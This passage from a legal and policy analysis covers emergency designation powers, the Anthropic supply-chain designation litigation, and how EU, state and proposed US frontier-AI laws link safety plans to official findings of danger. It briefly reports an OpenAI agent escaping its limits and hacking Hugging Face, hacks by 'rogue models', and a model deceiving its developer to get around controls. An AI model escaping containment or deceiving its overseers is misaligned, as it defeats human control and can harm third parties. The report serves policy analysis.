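A federal agency also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, under what the Supreme Court calls the major questions doctrine. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks facing American AI rules, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could control the release of AI models. Declaring an emergency does not remove this requirement. In February 2026 the Court held that a president who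 had declared national emergencies under a 1977 law could not use that law to impose tariffs, because Congress had not included that power.

### What the authority must prove

Courts have faced this question most often in cases about the emergency standards that OSHA can issue without the usual notice and comment. To issue one, OSHA must find that workers face a "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is "necessary" to protect them. The standard takes effect at once, and OSHA is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months.

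OSHA issued nine such standards between 1971 and 1983, and opponents challenged six. Courts blocked those on pesticides, commercial diving, benzene and asbestos, and struck down part of the one on fourteen carcinogens. Of the six, only the standard for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, remained intact.

The asbestos case shows how a standard can fail both tests. In 1983 OSHA cut the exposure limit to a quarter of its previous level and estimated that six months of lower exposure would save about 80 lives. A federal appeals court found the estimate too uncertain. It also thought OSHA could get much of the benefit by enforcing existing rules, such as those on respirators, so the new standard was not "necessary". The second objection is a problem for any authority that has neglected enforcement, because that neglect can be used to argue against its emergency powers.

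The best-known defeat was that of OSHA's Covid-19 rule. In November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million workers, and OSHA expected it to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked it on January 13, 2022, by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had told OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, while people also caught Covid-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. It did not deny that the disease was dangerous, and it added that OSHA could still target jobs with a special risk, such as those in particularly crowded workplaces. The three dissenters answered that a virus spreading among people who share a room for eight hours a day is a workplace danger, and that the statute's words plainly covered it.

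A statute can let a regulator act before harm is certain. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), a case about lead in petrol, the federal appeals court in Washington held that EPA could act on a risk without proof of actual harm. The court accepted that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a likely but smaller harm. The threshold formula rests on the same idea, so a drafter who wants early action should use a word such as "endanger" or "risk" and avoid "grave danger".

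### Why a standby duty is easier to defend

If Congress itself had required large employers to have a vaccine-or-test plan and carry it out when an official designated an epidemic, the majority's main objection would not have applied. New York's legislature did something similar when it passed a law on airborne disease in workplaces.

A standby plan also leaves the authority less to prove during an emergency. OSHA had to show mid-emergency that the danger was grave and that its chosen measures were necessary, feasible and better than the alternatives. With a standby plan, the authority can settle most of this in advance, with public comment and time to answer it, and then has to prove only that the designated hazard has arrived. Mark and Scher worry that rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI, but a standby plan allows most of that work to be done before the emergency.

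Firms can also sue before the regulator designates a hazard, when a court has time to consider the case. The federal workplace safety law gives a firm sixty days to ask an appeals court to review a new OSHA standard. A similar clause would suit a standby rule, although a judge might decline to rule on a duty that has never applied to anyone. A drafter can reduce that risk by stating that firms may challenge the plan requirements as soon as the agency publishes them.

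Drafting a rule in advance, however, does not give OSHA more authority. If the agency wrote a standby rule for epidemics under its existing powers, the rule would face the same objection as in 2022.

### What hearing firms get, and when

The Constitution's guarantee of due process usually requires notice and a chance to object before the government takes away liberty or property. But the government does not have to hold individual hearings when it treats everyone alike. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing each owner. New York's designation of Covid-19 applied to every private employer, so individual employers had no strong claim to a hearing first. The claim is stronger when a designation affects only a few firms or depends on facts about one of them.

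Recent cases on Chinese companies show what process a regulator may owe a company before designating it. Congress requires the Defense Department to publish a list of "Chinese military companies", which lose access to certain federal contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for the appeals court in Washington that the department should have warned Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply, at least in writing, before making the listing final. The government argued that a warning would help companies hide their ties to Beijing. The court wanted a "particularized" reason for delaying notice, and noted that Hesai had already been on the list and knew of the department's interest.

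Hesai won because the listing both damaged its reputation and barred it from contracts. Four days earlier, the drone maker DJI had lost its own due process claim in the same court. DJI had argued that being listed shut it out of its trade, but the judges pointed to its 90 per cent share of the world's consumer drone market, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

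Both companies stayed on the list while the government or a lower court reconsidered, but the department still lost time because of the errors. In DJI's case, the unclassified report's section on the company's contribution to China's defence industry was blacked out except for its heading. A trial judge had filled the gap from other material, but the appeals court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. On August 7, another judge blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug services firm, after finding all three of the department's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

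A drafter can place the hearing at three points.

| When firms are heard | Advantage | Cost | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duties start | Catches factual errors before they do damage | Adds days to the lead time | The procedure the court required for Hesai |
| Soon after the duties start | Protection begins at once | Firms pay for a mistaken designation until the review | Federal orders to stop dangerous surface mining |
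| When a court approves | A judge outside the agency decides | Depends on a judge's speed and grasp of technical evidence | EPA's emergency power over air pollution |

In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the mining procedure, which let inspectors stop work at once if they found an imminent danger and required the government to answer a request for relief within five days. EPA's power combines the second and third approaches. EPA normally has to ask a court to stop pollution that poses an imminent danger, but it can issue its own order if going to court would take too long. That order expires after 60 days unless EPA has sued by then.

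Review soon after activation suits most standby plans. In the earlier outbreak, cases doubled every three and a half days, so giving firms even two days to reply before activation would have raised daily infections by about half. The best time to hear a firm about its own circumstances is when the authority approves its plan, because then only the hazard itself is in question during the emergency. For a slow hazard such as a solvent, the authority should hear firms before the plans take effect.

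The case for requiring court approval is stronger if the duties would stop someone from publishing. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept licensing rules for the release of AI models, but would presume that classifying AI research is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### The designation of Anthropic

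A dispute between the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic may show how an official can abuse a designation, though two courts have disagreed about whether he did.

The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law that compels firms essential to national security to supply the government.

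On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3 under two statutes, one of which was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to Mondaq, only the appeals court in Washington can review FASCSA designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

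On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the first designation and the president's directive (Fortune, 2026). She delayed it for a week so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). On April 8 the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

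Lin made her ruling final on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she gave a list of procedural failures as her reasons.

- The department wrote its four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and he signed the determination two business days later.
- Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.
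- The statute requires the secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The record repeated those words but did not discuss any such measures.
- The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to the model once the department has installed it, and the government later dropped the claim.

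Michael also emailed the company the day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She cancelled the designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive, but left the department free to buy from someone else.

On September 25 the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The two rulings disagree on nearly every point.

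| Issue | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Whether the company must mean harm | Yes, the law is aimed at covert attacks | No, the company's actions are enough |
| Whether notice could come afterwards | No, the government had shown no urgency | Yes, because war with Iran had just begun |
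| Whether it was retaliation | Yes | No, it followed a refused contract term |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a weapon relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it fears the ruling turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to force contractors to accept the government's terms.

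The majority had a fair point that a military should not have to rely on software whose maker may train it to refuse, but the department could have met that concern by choosing another supplier. The claim of urgency is even weaker. The department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it could probably have waited a few days for a written reply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority dismissed this continued use as limited.

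On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the government had reached its conclusion first and found the justification afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation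 as in force in the meantime.

### Naming a company and naming a hazard

The Anthropic case is weak evidence about designations of hazards. Hegseth designated one company, which had just argued with him in public, and labeled it a threat to its own country. When New York designated Covid-19, it accused no employer of anything and gave every private employer the same duties. An official who wanted to punish a critic by designating a hazard would have to burden the critic's competitors too.

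Standby plans also limit what an official can add to a designation. Hegseth ordered contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. With standby plans, a health commissioner who designates a disease can start only plans that already exist.

The difference between designating a hazard and designating a company shrinks when very few firms create the hazard. Suppose a commissioner designates "discharges of dyeing salts above the town's intake", and only one dye works discharges there. The designation would regulate only that company, and a court would probably consider this effect. If the owner had recently criticised the commissioner, the case would look much like Anthropic's.

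Some of the lessons carry over. The two courts partly disagreed over the words "subvert" and "manipulate", and since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret such words themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading. A vague verb in the definition of a hazard could let an official designate conduct that the legislature never considered. The required finding on less intrusive measures became a stock phrase, which could happen to any finding that a statute lets officials make without explaining their reasoning. Lawsuits are also slow. Lin's first injunction came 23 days after the formal determination, and her final ruling came 177 days after it. The Washington court took 206 days, longer than New York's designation of Covid-19 lasted.

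### A drafter's checklist

| Clause | Suggested content | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | "Substantial evidence of a risk serious enough to justify the active duties, considering its likelihood and severity"; no need to show that harm is more likely than not | OSHA's difficulty in proving "grave danger" |
| Written reasons | Published with the designation, covering each criterion, the milder measures considered and why they fall short; signed by someone with no dealings with the firms | Reasons written after the decision, or by a negotiator |
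| Scope | A hazard defined by physical facts or test results, never by a firm's name, opinions or contract terms; no duties beyond the standby plans | A hazard finding aimed at one company |
| Deadline | Expiry on a set date, with fresh evidence for each renewal | The open-ended power struck down in Michigan |
| Review | A written objection answered within five days, then a named court on a fast schedule | A ruling that arrives after the hazard has gone |

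The review clause should also say what happens to the duties if a court finds a mistake in the designation. Judges left Hesai on the list while the department repaired its procedure, but cancelled the first Anthropic designation outright. A hazard statute could suspend the costly stages at once and keep the cheap first stage in force for fourteen days while the authority corrects its reasons. If the court finds no hazard, all the duties should end.

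## What AI laws and bills do when an authority finds danger

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Together, their laws and bills include most elements of New York's HERO Act. Several laws require developers to write safety plans, and some laws and bills let an official act on a dangerous model. But none of the main laws or bills puts the developer's plan into effect when an official finds danger. The table shows the status of each in early December 2026.

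| Instrument | Plan duty | Who may find danger | What follows | Does the finding activate the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | For models with "systemic risk", through a voluntary code | The European Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Duties to test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure it; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model | No, the finding comes before the plan |
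| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, at all times | Nobody | Nothing | There is no finding |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, at all times | Nobody | Nothing | There is no finding |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 | Yes, at all times, with audits | The Commerce Secretary | An order suspending or restricting the model | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in October 2026 | Yes, at all times | The Commerce Department, which must then convince a judge | A court order halting the model | Not in any published account |
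| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Nobody; government testing is voluntary | Nothing binding | There is no plan |
| Export-control order of June 12, 2026 | No | The Commerce Department | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days | No |

### The EU designates first and gets the plan afterwards

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the power to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* gives a model this status if its capabilities are advanced enough, and presumes that they are if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

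The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of 60 scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, says the alerts are meant to inform the Commission's AI Office of models it might otherwise miss. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computing power, test results and the number of users.

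None of these criteria depends on whether the model is causing harm now. The designation is closer to EPA's list of hazardous air pollutants than to New York's designation of Covid-19, because it classifies a model rather than declaring an emergency. It has no expiry date, but after six months a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer whose model has this status must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. Releasing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

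Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under the code, developers write a Safety and Security Framework, the closest thing to a standby plan in the EU's rules. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must describe who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the others are doing their jobs.

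New York required employers to write plans before it designated a disease. The EU reverses this order, because a developer has none of these duties until its model has systemic-risk status. This matters little for the largest models, because a developer knows how much computing power it has booked long before training ends. It matters more for a smaller model that the panel reports after release, because its developer might not start thinking about a framework until the day of the designation, when the public is already using the model.

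The Commission has a separate power for more acute danger, when it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk. It can then demand further safeguards or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also make binding any commitments a developer offers in talks. This power comes closest to linking a developer's own measures to an official's concern, but the developer and the Commission have to agree on the measures at the time.

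The unit in charge of this had 37 officials when enforcement began on August 2, 2026. On August 29, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned model security, outside testing and monitoring after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on its own initiative or after an alert. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

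### California and New York keep the plan in force all the time

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called it the first law of its kind in the country. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its transparency rules are substantially identical to California's, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock adds that Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits.

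New York's full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

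The developer operates the triggers in these frameworks. It has to define the capability level at which a model could become dangerous, test whether its models have reached that level, and apply safeguards based on the results. In effect, the developer is its own designating authority. The advantage is that the developer usually sees a new capability before anyone else does. The drawback is that it also pays for the safeguards and loses sales if it delays a release.

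A developer can also rewrite its plan. If it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop a safeguard it found too expensive and explain the decision a month later. An employer under the HERO Act had less freedom, because its plan could never be weaker than the state's model standard.

The laws also don't guarantee that a framework has much substance. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" document in general terms. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, can make rules that may reduce this problem. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department could.

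Neither state lets an official declare a model dangerous. New York's officials will receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, and can pass them to other agencies. If a developer ignores its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. The Act does not let anyone suspend a model, and it no longer contains the phrase "unreasonable risk", which the Reason Foundation had criticised in the 2025 bill.

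New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach would not have qualified on that ground, though it might have qualified on another if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise, OpenAI could have chosen not to report the escape to New York's regulator.

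### What the US government did without a law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to hack. The White House responded in June with an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government could have access to models up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

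On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use it. Bullock writes that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company cut off access to two models that day, the department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day.

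The case for the order rests on what such a model could do in the wrong hands. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the earlier Mythos model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A vulnerability prompted the order against Fable 5. If the vulnerability let users get past the safeguards, attackers could have kept exploiting it for as long as the model was public. The voluntary program could not have stopped that, because nobody had to take part. Commentators disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was, and Bullock did not take a side on whether the order was wise.

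Bullock objects to the method. The government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control that opposes licensing AI models, argues that every model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, so every developer would face the same threat without knowing when or why the government might act. Bullock wants stronger regulation and the newsletter wants lighter regulation, but both conclude that Congress should pass a law with clear procedures.

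OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, which Lawfare's analysis treats as further evidence of a licensing system in practice. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just shown what it could do to a developer's best products. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing program, which made the program hard to scrutinise.

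None of this used a safety plan. Anthropic had published one in December 2025 to comply with California's law, describing its safeguards and how it would respond to an incident. No account of the June order mentions that plan. Commerce officials had only an all-or-nothing measure available, and they had not decided in advance which smaller steps would have been enough.

### The FRONTIER Act has a plan and an emergency power

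Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were already working on a federal law. Their first text, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have required published frameworks and created licensed auditors. It would also have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The draft included no power to halt a model. Bullock could not tell what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate, and he called the draft "net-negative as written".

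On July 23, Obernolte and Franklin introduced a shorter bill (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), which Bullock called "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer to publish and follow a framework, and undergo a yearly audit, if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

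Under the emergency power in Section 8, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk resembles New York's and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close to allow this. The table shows the slowest path an order could take.

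| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

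This is much more careful than the HERO Act's single sentence about designation. The Secretary must justify the order at the hearing, give written reasons for a final order, state in each order what would end it, and withdraw it when the danger has passed. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of a developer that only just reaches the $5 billion level, and a person who wilfully breaks one can go to prison.

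The weakness is that a developer can challenge a provisional order in court only after a final order replaces it, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June, and a provisional order of that length would end without any court deciding whether the Secretary had been right. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, but even one mistaken suspension is expensive. In the first weeks, the developer's best hope would be to apply to the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

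### Who would raise the alarm

If a verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. This duty covers only the largest developers, roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. Other developers' incident reports go to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who has no duty to pass them on. According to the commentary, the Secretary appoints this official without Senate confirmation, and the bill provides no money for the office.

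The bill also does not require the Secretary to answer a referral. The Secretary could ignore one, just as New York's health commissioner could lawfully ignore the rising case counts of July 2021. The bill sets a deadline for nearly every step after an order but none for deciding whether to issue one.

Its reporting duty is better than New York's because any loss of control counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours. The emergency power would probably not have applied, since the breach fell far below the bill's threshold. That threshold depends only on the size of the harm. It excludes a 10 per cent chance of $900 million in damage, which is an expected loss of $90 million, but could include a 5 per cent chance of $1.1 billion, which is an expected loss of $55 million. Under the threshold formula, the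 excluded hazard would be the greater concern.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after the breach and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

### Two halves that never meet

Section 4 of the bill requires the framework, and Section 8 creates the emergency order but doesn't mention the framework. The Secretary would have to write the restrictions during the emergency, for a system that the developer's engineers understand much better.

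An order can depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", and it must describe any corrective action that would end the danger. A Secretary could use either provision to require steps from the developer's own framework, if the framework contains any that can be ordered. Section 4 covers how the developer assesses risk, protects its models and responds to incidents, but not how many hours the developer needs to cut off a group of users, or what would happen to a hospital or bank that relies on the model. A developer with an excellent framework under Section 4 might therefore still have to improvise when it received a suspension order.

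Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another order like the one in June if officials gave that reason. But an official who claimed a smaller danger, such as a vulnerability that might cost $200 million, could argue that the export laws were still available. That could make it easier to act on a small risk than on a catastrophic one, which the bill's drafters probably didn't intend.

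King supports the bill because it leaves technical standards to specialists licensed by the department, so Congress would not have to rewrite the law each time the technology changes. He points to two loopholes. A company that spends far more than $10 billion before it has any revenue would escape the top level, because that level covers only developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

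### Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been sharing a draft bill with members of Congress. The draft would require safety frameworks, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require evaluators who find an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but they would only have to register with the department. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

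The main difference is that the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency or officer could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk must involve the same 50 people or $1 billion and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

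Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court step in a statement. He compared it to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about abuse after its dispute with the Defense Department over the supply chain designation. Cimino conceded that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody uses the power, and promised changes to the clause overriding state laws.

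The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. CNA quotes Bullock calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

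The delay from going to court would depend on procedural details, which matter more than whether a judge or a Secretary decides. Mowshowitz notes that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notice to the firm. If Anthropic's draft allowed that, and let the judge act on the evaluator's report alone, the delay might be a day or two. It could be weeks if the department had to prove its case at a full hearing. A court is also less likely than a Secretary to act against a developer for political reasons, and it would give a developer in Anthropic's position in June the review that the FRONTIER Act postpones.

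The draft covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach better than the RAISE Act because, according to Cimino, it requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. A court could also halt a model that the developer uses only internally. It is unclear whether the draft would leave export controls in place. Cimino says it would, but according to reports of its text, no other federal officer could suspend a model. If he is right, the department could act without a judge, as it did in June.

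The News International points out that the company proposing these rules would have to follow them. This is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, although the same figures already appear in the state laws and the House bill.

### Where the bills stand

The House has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Nothing in the roundup suggests that her version would connect the emergency order to the developer's framework.

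Other proposals may compete with it. Senate majority leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists an "AI Kill Switch Act" that its sponsors proposed in response to hacks by rogue models. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to bar further testing of advanced models until the safeguards are adequate.

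The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois require. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office acknowledges this by naming their laws. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, so New York's RAISE Act would still apply wherever it is stricter.

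## Drafting a designation-triggered rule for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would provide for a developer's plan and an official's finding but would not link them. A drafter who wants to link them can start with promises that AI developers have already made.

An if-then commitment is a company's pledge that if its model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if necessary. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and later sketched abilities that could serve as tripwires (Karnofsky 2024). For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help. The commitment resembles a standby plan with a trigger, except that the company, rather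 than a regulator, designates the hazard.

### What became of the companies' promises

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have adopted one since. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists all twelve companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

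In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end its top executives' power to override that group.

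The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Until February 2026, the company implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) then announced version 3.0 of its policy, which removed that language. In the new version, protection strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights (the learned values that make up the model) became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

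Anthropic's reason, given in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar commitments. OpenAI has had a similar clause since 2025. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risks have changed and say so publicly.

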